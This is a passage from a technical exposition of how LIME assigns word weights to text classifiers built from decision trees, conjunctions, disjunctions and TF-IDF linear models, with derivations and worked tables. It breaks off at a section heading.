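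The formula also leaves out the ridge penalty, which Mardaoui and Garreau suspect starts to matter when the bandwidth or the number of copies is very small. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses an image version of LIME in which this problem is severe. Its kernel falls much faster than the one for text, so an image with a single patch missing gets a weight of e^(−16), about one ten-millionth. The penalty then outweighs the data and pulls the whole explanation towards zero.

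Mardaoui and Garreau assume that LIME alters a document only by deleting words. Their derivation uses only the model's output on each altered copy, so it also works if the software replaces words with a placeholder, as LIME does when set to treat each occurrence of a word separately. The weight then measures the word's effect relative to the placeholder's. Lopardo and colleagues used a placeholder and show that a word's weight is close to zero if the word and the placeholder contribute about equally to the network's output, even if the network assigns attention to the word.

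## Tree rules as sums of products, and the weights of a conjunction

If a model is a decision tree that tests which words are present, LIME's exact large-sample weights can be computed without the huge number of queries they would otherwise require. The tree can be written as a sum of conjunctions, and the weights of a conjunction have a closed form.

### From a tree to a sum of products

The restaurant rule can be written as a tree. The first test is for "food", and the output is 1 if the word is present. If it is missing, the next test is for "about", and the output is 0 if that word is missing too. If "about" is present, a last test for "everything" determines whether the output is 1 or 0. The tree has four end points, or leaves, each reached by a different path of tests.

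Let z_1, z_2 and z_3 be the presence indicators of "food", "about" and "everything". A path gets the factor z_j if it requires word j to be present, and 1 − z_j if it requires word j to be absent. The product of a path's factors is 1 for the copies that follow the path and 0 for all others.

| Path | Product | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| "food" present | z_1 | 1 |
| "food" absent, "about" absent | (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2) | 0 |
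| "food" absent, "about" present, "everything" absent | (1 − z_1) z_2 (1 − z_3) | 0 |
| "food" absent, "about" present, "everything" present | (1 − z_1) z_2 z_3 | 1 |

Every copy ends at one leaf, so exactly one of the four products equals 1. The tree's output is therefore the sum of the products, each multiplied by its leaf value. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calls this the leaf-sum representation. It works for any leaf values, including averages and class probabilities.

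The two leaves with value 0 contribute nothing, which leaves the form that Mardaoui and Garreau use:

g = z_1 + (1 − z_1) z_2 z_3.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

g = z_1 + z_2 z_3 − z_1 z_2 z_3.

When all three words are present, the first two terms add up to 2, so the last term subtracts 1 to correct for double counting. Each term is a conjunction with a coefficient of 1 or −1. Because the weights are linear in the model, the rule's word weights are those for "food" alone, plus those for the pair, minus those for all three words.

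The same steps work for a tree of any size, though the number of terms can grow quickly. A path that requires q words to be absent has q factors of the form 1 − z_j, and multiplying them out produces 2^q conjunctions. With ten such words there are 1,024. But the average kernel weight of the copies on which a conjunction fires depends only on its length. For a path that requires p words to be present and q to be absent, the average needed is

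Σ_k (−1)^k C(q, k) α_{p+k},

where k runs from 0 to q and C(q, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the q words. For a path with ten absent words, this takes 11 α coefficients, so even deep trees need little computation.

The expansion also does not depend on how the tree is arranged. A different tree for the restaurant rule could start with "about". If "about" is present, it tests for "everything" and outputs 1 if that word is present too. In all other cases it tests for "food". This tree has "food" at the bottom of both branches, but its products expand to the same three terms, so LIME must give the two trees the same large-sample weights.

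### Tests on words that the document lacks

A tree trained on thousands of reviews tests for many words that are not in the review being explained. LIME only deletes words, so such a word is missing from every copy and its presence indicator z_j is always 0. If a path requires the word to be present, the path's product is always 0 and its leaf can be removed. If a path requires the word to be absent, the factor 1 − z_j is always 1 and can be left out. The remaining tree is smaller and tests only words in the review.

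For example, if a review contains "food" and "about" but not "everything", the restaurant rule reduces to z_1. LIME then gives "food" a weight of 1 and "about" a weight of 0. These weights are right for that review, because without "everything", "about" cannot affect the rule's output on any copy.

The reduction can also remove a word that the document contains. With z_e for "excellent" and z_r for "refund", the earlier tree that tests for these two words is z_e + (1 − z_e)(1 − z_r). In a review that contains "excellent" but not "refund", z_r is 0 and the expression simplifies to 1. "Excellent" gets no weight, even though it is the only word the tree tests to reach its prediction, because deleting it would send the copy to the second test, which also leads to an output of 1.

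Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, extend this translation to numerical features. They compare the input with a baseline that supplies the values of missing features. If only the input's value meets a condition on the path, the product gets a factor for the feature's presence. If only the baseline's value meets it, the product gets a factor for the feature's absence. If both values meet it, the condition adds no factor, and if neither does, the leaf is unreachable. In their example, a path requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. The patient's values are 35, 60 and 200, and the baseline's are 60, 80 and 180. The input reaches the leaf only if age is present and sugar is missing. Cholesterol adds no factor because 200 and 180 are both below 210. For LIME, the baseline is an empty text. A word that the document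 lacks has the same value in the document and the baseline, so a condition on it either adds no factor or rules the leaf out.

### From one tree to a forest

The translation also covers random forests by linearity, since a forest is a sum of products in which each leaf value is divided by the number of trees. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) also uses linearity, but for other attribution methods. It splits a tree into one function per path, works out each feature's contribution to each path, and adds them up.

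Calculations of this kind are practical for large models. Nadel and Wettenstein trained 100 trees with a maximum depth of six on network intrusion data, which gives at most 6,400 leaves. Their method computed Shapley values for about three million rows, averaged over about five million baselines, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. They note that their approach works for any attribution that is linear in the model. LIME's large-sample weights have this property, so someone who has the trees could in principle compute the weights exactly, while a user who can only query the model still has to sample.

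The translation has two limits. As with logistic regression, the weights do not simply add up if an ensemble sums its trees' scores and then converts the total into a probability. Each test must also depend only on whether a word is present. If a node tests whether the TF-IDF value of "food" exceeds 0.2, the result can change when LIME deletes some other word.

### The weights of a conjunction

Let f be a conjunction of p words that all occur in the document, so that f is the product of their presence indicators. The weight formula needs three kinds of average:

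- E[π f] is α_p, by the definition of the α coefficients.
- E[π z_j f] is also α_p if word j belongs to the rule. The factor z_j is already in the product, and squaring a number that is 0 or 1 changes nothing.
- E[π z_k f] is α_{p+1} if word k is outside the rule, because p + 1 words must then survive.

Substituting these averages into the formula gives Mardaoui and Garreau's Proposition 3. For a word j in the rule,

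β_j = (1/c) [σ_1 α_p + σ_2 α_p + (d − p) σ_3 α_{p+1} + (p − 1) σ_3 α_p],

and for a word k outside it,

β_k = (1/c) [σ_1 α_p + σ_2 α_{p+1} + (d − p − 1) σ_3 α_{p+1} + p σ_3 α_p].

Neither expression depends on which word j or k is, so all the words in the rule share one weight, and all the words outside it share another.

The difference between the two is the weight gap. The σ_1 terms cancel, and the rest combine into

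β_j − β_k = (1/c) (σ_2 − σ_3) (α_p − α_{p+1}).

Mardaoui and Garreau print σ_2 + σ_3 here, but subtracting their two expressions gives σ_2 − σ_3. The case p = 1 confirms the minus sign, since the gap for a single-word rule must be 1 and the plus sign gives 0.94 for a 30-word review at the default bandwidth. The error does not affect their conclusion, because σ_3 is small compared with σ_2 in a long document.

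The definitions of the constants also imply that σ_2 − σ_3 = c/(α_1 − α_2). The gap therefore simplifies to

β_j − β_k = (α_p − α_{p+1}) / (α_1 − α_2).

The numerator is the average kernel weight of the copies that keep all p words of the rule but lose one particular other word, k. The rule still fires on those copies, whereas it never fires without word j, which is in the rule. The copies that lose only k from this pair therefore help distinguish used words from unused ones, and they become rarer as the rule gets longer. The denominator is the same quantity for a one-word rule.

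### How the weights shrink with the length of the rule

At infinite bandwidth, α_p = (d − p)/((p + 1)d), and the numerator becomes

α_p − α_{p+1} = (d + 1) / ((p + 1)(p + 2)d).

For p = 1 this is (d + 1)/(6d). Dividing one by the other removes the document's length altogether:

β_j − β_k = 6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

At the default bandwidth, α_p has no such simple expression, but as the document gets longer it approaches the integral of (1 − t)^p ψ(t) for t from 0 to 1, where t is the share of words deleted and ψ(t) is the kernel weight. This integral is easy to evaluate numerically. The values below are calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, not reported by them. The last two columns multiply the gap by the number of words in the rule. In a long document, this product is nearly the words' total weight, because an unused word's weight is close to zero.

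| Words in the rule | Gap, infinite bandwidth | Gap, default bandwidth | Total, infinite bandwidth | Total, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

The weight of each word falls with every word that the rule adds. At infinite bandwidth, the total of the weights is 1 for rules of one or two words and falls for longer rules. At the default bandwidth, the total rises until the rule has three words, then falls, dropping below 1 at eight words. The weights shrink more slowly than at infinite bandwidth because the default kernel gives more weight to lightly altered copies, in which a conjunction is more likely to be intact. Document length matters much less. In a 30-word review, the gaps for two and three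 words are 0.64 and 0.44, barely different from those for a long document.

The way LIME samples its copies matters more. For images, LIME keeps each patch with probability 1/2. The constants in the weight formula have the same form, so the expression for the gap still holds, but at infinite bandwidth α_p is 1/2^p and the gap becomes 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui tested this prediction with a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape in a handwritten digit is bright. When the shape extended over p patches, each patch got a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). A patch in a five-patch rule therefore gets about 0.06, less than half of what a word gets in a five-word rule at infinite bandwidth. The two models have the same logical form, but their weights differ because five given words all remain in about a sixth of LIME's copies of a long text, while five given patches all remain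 in one in 32 copies of an image.

### What the weights reveal about a conjunction

LIME does well at selecting the right words for a single conjunction. In a 30-word review at the default bandwidth, each word of a five-word rule has a weight of about 0.24, while the other 25 words have weights between 0 and −0.003. Even for a ten-word rule, the gap between the rule's words and the others is about 0.08, several times the sampling noise of roughly 0.01 with 5,000 copies. Mardaoui and Garreau find it satisfying that words in the support get large weights and all others get small ones. The calculations confirm this pattern, provided that "large" means large compared with the weights of the unused words.

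The words of the rule also get equal weights, which is correct because a conjunction treats its words symmetrically. By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so how often the word occurs in the document makes no difference. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) contrasts this with Anchors, which explains a prediction with a short rule and can drop a word from that rule if the document repeats it often enough. If a user sets LIME to treat each occurrence as a separate unit, a review with four instances of "very" satisfies a test for "very" as long as at least one of them survives. The rule is then no longer a product of one indicator per word, and the equal weights no longer follow.

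The size of a weight is harder to interpret. Deleting any one word of a five-word conjunction from the original document lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the word's weight is only 0.24. A word that independently adds 0.24 to a model's score has the same weight. Five equal weights could therefore represent five small independent effects or one effect that requires all five words.

The surrogate's R², which LIME's software returns along with the weights, helps to tell these cases apart. It is the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. With all the words included and no sampling noise, R² is 1 for the additive model. For a conjunction in a 30-word review at the default bandwidth, the formulas imply an R² of about 0.81 with two words, 0.67 with three and 0.49 with five. A low R² is a good reason not to read each weight as the amount that a word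 adds, but it doesn't prove by itself that the model contains a conjunction, since a linear surrogate also fits other non-linear rules poorly.

### When a long rule drops off the list

Small weights can keep the words of a long rule out of an explanation that lists only a fixed number of words. Suppose a model's score for a 30-word review rises by 3 points for each of ten separate words, and by 10 points if five other words are all present. By linearity, the ten separate words get weights of about 3 each at the default bandwidth, and the five words get about 2.4 each. In the limit, LIME's default ten-word list contains the ten separate words and none of the five, although deleting any one of the five would lower the score by 10 points and deleting any one of the ten would lower it by only 3.

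This list has perfect precision but a recall of only two-thirds, and the user cannot see that an important part of the model is missing. Asking for 15 words would solve the problem here, but someone who doesn't know the model can't tell that 15 is the right number. The original tests by Ribeiro and colleagues could not reveal this weakness because their lists always had room for every feature the model used.

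A simpler failure occurs when a rule has more words than the list can hold. If the model is a conjunction of twelve words, all twelve have the same large-sample weight, and a ten-word list must omit two. Sampling noise determines which two, so the omitted words can change from one run to the next.

A deep tree can contain rules of this length, since each word that a path requires to be present adds a factor to its product. Nadel and Wettenstein note that XGBoost, a widely used program for training tree ensembles, has a default maximum depth of six. If a path requires six words to be present, the leaf adds about 0.18 times its value to the weight of each word in a long document at LIME's default bandwidth. A word can still get a large weight if many trees use it, but a combination that appears in only a few trees will add little to the weights of its words.

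### Rules that require a word to be absent

The conjunction weights also cover paths with absent words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "good" but not "not", and 0 otherwise. With z_g for "good" and z_n for "not", the rule is

z_g (1 − z_n) = z_g − z_g z_n.

A 30-word review that contains both words gives an output of 0. The first term gives "good" a weight of 1. The second term subtracts the weights of a two-word conjunction, which are 0.64 each at the default bandwidth, so "good" gets 0.36 and "not" gets −0.64. Both signs are right, since "good" can only raise the output and "not" can only lower it.

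The two weights differ in size even though each word can decide the output. "Good" affects the output only in copies without "not", while "not" affects it only in copies with "good". The default kernel counts copies that keep most of their words more heavily, which gives "not" more influence. At infinite bandwidth the weights are almost exactly 0.5 and −0.5, so the ranking of the two words by absolute weight depends on the bandwidth, but their signs and their presence on the list do not.

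### A test on a deeper rule

In the supplement to their paper, Mardaoui and Garreau test a more complex rule on a review with 29 distinct words. With z_b for "bad" and z_c for "character", the rule is

z_1 + (1 − z_1) z_2 z_3 + z_b + z_b z_c.

The paper describes this as a more complex decision tree, but because its output is 3 when all the words are present, it is best understood as the sum of the restaurant tree and a second tree. The second tree outputs 0 without "bad", 1 with "bad" but not "character", and 2 with both. The theory also applies to sums of trees. Over 100 runs of LIME, each with 5,000 copies and the default bandwidth, the weights again clustered around the predicted values.

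"Bad" received more weight than the other words. Mardaoui and Garreau comment that words used at several nodes get more weight. Here this happens because "bad" gets 1 from the term z_b in the expansion and about 0.64 from the conjunction z_b z_c, for a total of about 1.64, while "character" gets only the 0.64. The ranking is reasonable, because deleting "bad" from the review lowers the output by 2 and deleting "character" lowers it by 1.

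A word's weight depends on the terms that remain after the products are multiplied out and added, not on the number of nodes where the word appears. The restaurant rule has one tree with "food" at a single node and another with "food" at two, and "food" has the same weight in both. "Bad" gained weight from its second use because both of its terms have positive coefficients. A term with a negative coefficient would have reduced its weight.

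## Weights when any one of several words suffices

Suppose again that a model flags any review that contains "awful" or "broken", and that the review being explained contains both. With z_1 for "awful" and z_2 for "broken", this disjunction is

z_1 + z_2 − z_1 z_2.

The last term corrects for double counting when both words are present. It also lowers the weight of each word. "Awful" would get a weight of 1 if it were the model's only word, but it gets less here because "broken" can produce the same output by itself.

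### Writing a disjunction as a sum of conjunctions

A disjunction outputs 0 only if all its words are missing. For p words it is therefore

1 − (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2) … (1 − z_p).

With three words, multiplying out gives

z_1 + z_2 + z_3 − z_1 z_2 − z_1 z_3 − z_2 z_3 + z_1 z_2 z_3.

Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion-exclusion. The sum contains every possible conjunction of the words, with a plus sign if the conjunction has an odd number of words and a minus sign if it has an even number. A ten-word disjunction expands to 1,023 terms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) treats such rules as an exception to its finding that a few conjunctions can usually describe a neural network's output, because a single "or" expands into many "ands".

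Conjunctions can also be translated into disjunctions. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) proves that a sum of disjunctions can reproduce a model's outputs on all subsets of the input just as well as a sum of conjunctions. For instance, the conjunction "awful and broken" equals z_1 + z_2 minus the disjunction "awful or broken". The choice between the two forms depends on which is shorter, and for a rule such as "boring or disappointing", that is the disjunction.

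LIME's weights are linear in the model, so the weights for a disjunction follow from those for the conjunctions in its expansion. Let g_k be the difference in weight between a word in a k-word conjunction and a word the model ignores. "Awful" gains 1 from its own term and loses g_2 from the pair, so its gap is 1 − g_2. In a three-word disjunction, each word appears in one single-word term, two pairs and one triple, so its gap is 1 − 2g_2 + g_3. Terms that do not contain the word do not affect its gap, because they give it the same weight as an ignored word.

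At infinite bandwidth, g_2 is 0.5 and g_3 is 0.3. A two-word disjunction therefore has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a three-word disjunction has a gap of 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. Conjunctions with the same number of words have the same gaps.

### Why "and" and "or" get the same weights

The match holds for any number of words. Collecting the terms of the expansion gives the gap of a p-word disjunction as

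E[π z_k (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2) … (1 − z_p)] / (α_1 − α_2),

where k is any word outside the rule. The numerator is the average kernel weight of the copies that have lost every word of the rule but kept word k. For a conjunction, the numerator covers the copies that have kept every word of the rule but lost word k. One description turns into the other if "kept" and "lost" change places.

At infinite bandwidth, this exchange makes no difference to the averages. LIME is as likely to delete 5 words of a 30-word review as to keep only 5, and it chooses every set of a given size with equal probability. The only asymmetry is that LIME can randomly draw an empty copy but never an intact one. Neither copy affects the gap, because both numerators require at least one kept word and one lost word. The gap is therefore 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) for both kinds of rule. The weights differ slightly because of the empty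 copy. In a 30-word review, they are 0.499 for a two-word conjunction and 0.501 for a two-word disjunction.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses the same symmetry between "and" and "or" to define correct explanations of logic gates. Every input matters when an "and" gate outputs 1 or an "or" gate outputs 0. LIME for text cannot explain the second case, because an "or" over words outputs 0 only when the review contains none of them, and LIME has presence indicators only for words in the review.

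A user who sees weights of 0.5 for "awful" and 0.5 for "broken" therefore cannot tell whether the model needs both words or whether either one is enough. This matters to anyone who wants to change the prediction, because deleting "awful" alone changes it only if the model needs both.

The weights can also fail to show which words must appear together. Lopardo and Garreau tested a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good". LIME gave all four words the same weight. The expansion gives each word a gap of g_2 − g_4, which is 0.30 at infinite bandwidth and 0.32 at the default in a long document. A rule that paired "not" with "good" and "very" with "bad" would have the same weights at every bandwidth.

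The surrogate's intercept, which LIME's usual display leaves out, does differ between "and" and "or". At infinite bandwidth in a long document, it is about −0.17 for a two-word conjunction and 0.17 for a two-word disjunction. However, the rest of the model also affects the intercept, so deleting one of the words and querying the model again is a simpler test.

### How the bandwidth separates the two rules

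A finite bandwidth breaks the symmetry between conjunctions and disjunctions, because the kernel gives more weight to copies with fewer words removed. A copy with only one word removed can show that the word belongs to a conjunction. Showing that a word belongs to a disjunction requires a copy with all of its possible substitutes removed, and the kernel gives such copies less weight.

The table gives the gaps in a long document, calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas. The gaps nearly equal the weights because unused words get weights of almost zero.

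| Words in the rule | Either rule, infinite bandwidth | Conjunction, default bandwidth | Disjunction, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

At the default bandwidth, each word of a five-word disjunction gets about a fifth of the weight of a word in a five-word conjunction. With ten words, the disjunction is almost constant over LIME's copies, so there is little variation for the word weights to explain. It outputs 0 only if all ten words are removed, and those copies have about 0.5% of the total kernel weight, compared with 9% at infinite bandwidth.

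Each word's weight also falls as the document contains more of the rule's words. If a review contains "awful" but not "broken", the rule reduces to a test for "awful", which gets a weight of 1. Adding "broken" to the review lowers the weight of "awful" to 0.37, though the model and its output are unchanged. If the rule included a third word and the review contained all three, each would get 0.17. The total weight also falls, from 1 to 0.73 and then 0.50.

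A user can infer the type of rule from the size of the weights only if they know how much the rule contributes to the output. Two weights of 0.63 suggest a conjunction and two of 0.37 a disjunction, but a model whose score rises by 0.58 only when both words are present also gives each word a weight of about 0.37.

Comparing two bandwidths is more reliable. As the bandwidth falls from infinity to the default, the weights of a two-word conjunction rise from 0.50 to 0.63, while those of a two-word disjunction fall from 0.50 to 0.37. The direction of the change does not depend on how much the rule contributes. The comparison needs no further queries to the model, because the bandwidth affects only the fit and both fits can use the same copies. In a model with many overlapping rules, though, a word may belong to both conjunctions and disjunctions, and the two effects can offset each other.

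### Deleting one word at a time

As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the gap approaches 1 for a conjunction and 0 for a disjunction of two or more words. Eventually only the original document and the copies that have lost a single word count in the fit. For a document with d distinct words, these are d + 1 different texts, and the surrogate has d + 1 coefficients, so it can match the model's outputs on all of them exactly. Its output on the original is the intercept plus all the word weights. Deleting word j removes β_j from that sum, which means that

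β_j = f(D) − f(D without j),

where D is the full set of words. The weight of each word is simply the drop in the output when that word alone is deleted.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, prove this result for LIME-type fits in general and list several published methods that score features this way, including occlusion, which covers one part of an image at a time. For a 30-word review, direct deletion needs only 31 queries. LIME with a tiny bandwidth would query 5,000 copies, of which only about 167 on average have lost exactly one word, and the rest would add almost nothing to the fit.

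Deleting one word at a time gives every word in a conjunction a score of 1, because losing any of them turns the output to 0. For a disjunction, the same procedure gives every word a score of 0 as long as the document contains at least two of its words. The greedy method that Ribeiro and colleagues compared with LIME had this weakness.

Covert and colleagues also describe the opposite procedure, which starts with an empty input and adds one feature at a time. It corresponds to a kernel that counts only the empty text and the texts with a single word, so each word of a disjunction gets 1 and each word of a conjunction of two or more words gets 0. At any finite bandwidth, LIME's kernel gives more weight to texts closer to the full document, so it favours conjunctions over disjunctions.

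The problem also affects methods that don't delete anything. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays level. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough to keep it at its maximum. The gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, is also zero for both inputs. The paper's method instead compares the input with a reference input, such as one where both values are 0, so it accounts for the full rise in output.

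Sarpong and Commey attribute this failure, known as saturation, to the shape of the model near the input, and conclude that any purely local method is vulnerable to it. They remedy it for gradients by averaging over a path that leads away from the input. LIME's wide neighbourhood has a similar effect because it includes many copies that lack "broken". This width makes LIME's explanations less local, but it also lets LIME find the words of a disjunction.

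### Is zero the right answer?

Whether "awful" should get a weight of zero depends on what it means for the model to use the word. Zero is correct under the necessity criterion but wrong under containment, dependence and sufficiency.

Under the sampled-effect criterion, whether a weight of zero is correct depends on which copies of the review the explainer samples. With LIME's usual copies, zero is wrong. But suppose the rule accepts any of three words, the review contains all three, and the explainer samples only copies with a single word removed. Every copy then contains at least two of the three words, so removing one more never changes the output, and zero is correct for that explainer.

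Giving "awful" a weight of zero is reasonable. Covert and colleagues connect the removal of features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ only in whether a factor is present. By that comparison, "awful" makes no difference to this review. A weight of zero is also useful to someone who can edit only one word, since it correctly indicates that deleting "awful" will not help.

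Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, argue against judging each input by hiding it alone. They imagine asking someone who knows logic for the value of "1 or 1", and then hiding the first number. The answer is still 1, so the first number seems irrelevant. The second number seems irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves nothing to explain the answer. They call this an incorrect explanation and propose looking at all subsets of the inputs, an approach that leads to Shapley values.

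Deleting "awful" or "broken" alone doesn't change the output, so each gets a weight of zero, but deleting both does change it. A user who sees the zeros may mistake both words for filler like "the", whose deletion has no effect whatever other words are deleted. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) defines a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. An irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in such a set stay fixed. By this definition, "awful" and "broken" are both relevant, and "the" is not.

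Redundancy makes the problem worse in practice, because each word matters less when a review contains more evidence for its label. If a review has five words that each suffice, an explanation based on single deletions would be all zeros, even though the model has more grounds for its output than it would with one such word. Covert and colleagues similarly warn that groups of correlated features can get scores near zero when removed individually, even if they matter collectively.

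A weight of zero is therefore wrong if the question is which words a model relies on. LIME's default weight of 0.37 identifies the right set of words, because the gap is positive for every disjunction at every bandwidth above zero. That weight is harder to defend as a measure of importance. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 if a review contains "awful" or "broken", and by 0.4 if it contains "late". At the default bandwidth, LIME ranks "late" slightly above both of the other words. This order is right for someone choosing a single word to delete, but not for someone asking what accounts for most of the score.

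### The weights of the restaurant rule

The restaurant rule ("food", or both "about" and "everything") combines both kinds of logic. Its expansion, z_1 + z_2 z_3 − z_1 z_2 z_3, has three terms, and each word's gap is the sum of what it gets from them:

| Term | "food", infinite bandwidth | "about" and "everything" (each), infinite bandwidth | "food", default bandwidth | "about" and "everything" (each), default bandwidth |
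|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| z_2 z_3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| − z_1 z_2 z_3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The default values are for a long document. In a 30-word review at infinite bandwidth, each of the 27 words that the model ignores gets a weight of about 0.001.

Narrowing the bandwidth from infinity to the default lowers the weight of "food" but hardly changes the weights of "about" and "everything". This is because "food" loses weight only through the last term, as a word in a disjunction does, while the other two words gain about as much from their own pair as they lose through the last term.

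Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on this rule, using a review with 35 distinct words. For this review, their formulas predict weights of 0.56 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two words, and the runs agreed closely. Even the smaller weights are far larger than the sampling noise, and so far larger than the weights of the unused words. Any list of three or more words should therefore include all three that the model uses. Lopardo and Garreau found the same order for a rule of the same form, which outputs 1 if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". "Good" had the highest average weight over 100 runs, and "not" and "bad" had equal, lower weights.

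Simpler methods do worse on the restaurant rule. Deleting one word at a time gives all three words a score of zero, since none is necessary. Adding one word at a time to an empty text gives "food" a score of 1 and the other two zero, since neither has any effect alone. Only a method that changes more than one word at a time can find all three.

Mardaoui and Garreau also varied the bandwidth, using a review with 29 distinct words, and report that the weights change slightly while their order stays the same. They are right about the order, but the change can be large. By their formulas, the weights are about 0.6 for "food" and 0.2 for the others at ν = 0.35, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 at ν = 0.05. The narrower bandwidth therefore removes most of the weight of "food" and makes the weights vary more between runs, so the words the model uses become harder to distinguish from the rest.

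With enough copies, LIME ranks the words of this rule correctly at any bandwidth above zero. "Food" has a larger weight than "about" by (1 − g_3) − (g_2 − g_3) = 1 − g_2, which is the gap of a two-word disjunction and is always positive. "About" has a larger weight than the unused words by g_2 − g_3, which is positive because g_k falls with each word added to a conjunction.

Even as the weights approach 0, the weight on "food" stays about twice the weight on "about" or "everything". At a very small bandwidth, most of the remaining evidence comes from copies that have lost two words. Among these, the output turns to 0 only when the deleted pair is "food" and "about" or "food" and "everything", so "food" is in both pairs.

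### Words near the root of a tree

Mardaoui and Garreau say of their experiment that words near the root of the tree get more weight. In their tree, "food" is tested first and has the largest weight. But the weights depend only on the expansion, not on the tree's layout.

"Food" gets more weight because it suffices alone, which gives it a single-word term with a coefficient of 1. "About" and "everything" suffice only together, so their largest positive term is a pair. The order of the tests in the tree does not cause the difference. In the equivalent tree with "about" at the root and "food" at the bottom, the predicted weights for the 35-word review are still 0.20 for "about" and 0.56 for "food".

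A conjunction is another counterexample. A tree for "slow and cold and rude" might test "slow" first and "rude" last, but all three words have the same weight, because the output is 1 only if all three are present.

The remark may still describe a tendency in trained trees. Programs that build trees from data usually put the test that best separates the classes at the root, and a word that decides many cases by itself is a natural choice for that test. The rule the tree has learned then explains both the word's position and its weight. A user who sees a large weight can conclude that the word has a strong average effect on the model's output over LIME's copies, but not that the model tests it first.

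## Models that weigh word frequencies or binned numbers

The rules so far test only whether a word is present. Many text classifiers add up scores that depend on how often each word occurs, and models of tabular data compare numbers with thresholds. In both cases, LIME's surrogate still takes ones and zeros as input. Its explanations are fairly good for models that use word frequencies, but can be misleading for trees that split on numbers.

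### Linear models on TF-IDF

A linear model on TF-IDF numbers outputs

Σ_j λ_j φ_j,

where λ_j is the model's coefficient for word j and φ_j is the word's TF-IDF value. If φ_j stayed the same in every copy that keeps word j, each word would add a fixed amount and LIME would recover these amounts exactly. But the last step of TF-IDF divides every value by the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares), so deleting words shortens the list and raises the values of the rest. If the deleted words supplied a share H of the original sum of squares, the value of each surviving word becomes

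φ_j / √(1 − H).

Deleting words that supply three-quarters of the sum therefore doubles the value of every other word. The exact large-sample weights depend on the average of 1/√(1 − H) over every set of words that LIME might delete, which is impractical to compute for a long document. Mardaoui and Garreau approximate this average by evaluating 1/√(1 − H) at the average H. They assume an infinite bandwidth and a long document in which no word dominates.

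Take a model that outputs φ_j for one word j. Copies that keep word j have lost a third of the sum of squares on average, which multiplies φ_j by √(3/2) ≈ 1.22. Copies that keep both word j and some other word k have lost a quarter, which multiplies it by √(4/3) ≈ 1.15. About half of all copies keep word j and a third keep both words, so the weight gap is

(1.22/2 − 1.15/3) φ_j / (α_1 − α_2) ≈ 1.36 φ_j,

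because α_1 − α_2 is about 1/6. The other words get weights close to zero. By linearity, a model with many coefficients has

β_j ≈ 1.36 λ_j φ_j.

LIME therefore ranks words by coefficient times TF-IDF value, not by coefficient alone. Mardaoui and Garreau consider this desirable, and it is reasonable for explaining a single prediction, since the product λ_j φ_j is the word's contribution to the output.

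### Two words with the same coefficient

Suppose a review has 30 distinct words, all equally common in the collection. "Slow" occurs twice and every other word once. The model gives "slow" and "cold" a coefficient of 1 and all other words 0. The squared word counts sum to 4 + 29 = 33, so "slow" has a TF-IDF value of 2/√33 ≈ 0.35 and "cold" has 0.17. The approximation predicts weights of 0.47 for "slow" and 0.24 for "cold". The exact weights at the default bandwidth are 0.42 and 0.22.

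"Slow" gets about twice the weight of "cold" because it occurs twice. If the coefficient of "cold" were 1.5, "slow" would still rank first, so a user who reads the list as a ranking of the model's coefficients would get the order wrong.

The other 28 words each get a weight of about −0.01. This is correct, because deleting one of them shortens the list and raises the model's output from 0.522 to 0.530. Under the dependence criterion, the model uses these words even though their coefficients are zero.

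The effect grows when many words move the output in the same direction. Suppose half the words of a long document each contribute the same positive amount a, and the other half have coefficients of zero but similar TF-IDF values. At the default bandwidth, the exact averages give weights of about 0.98a to the contributing words and −0.33a to the rest, while the formula with 1.36 predicts zero for the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau drew their coefficients from a Gaussian distribution, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled, and this error would have been hard to see in their experiments.

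### Why the approximation works at the default bandwidth

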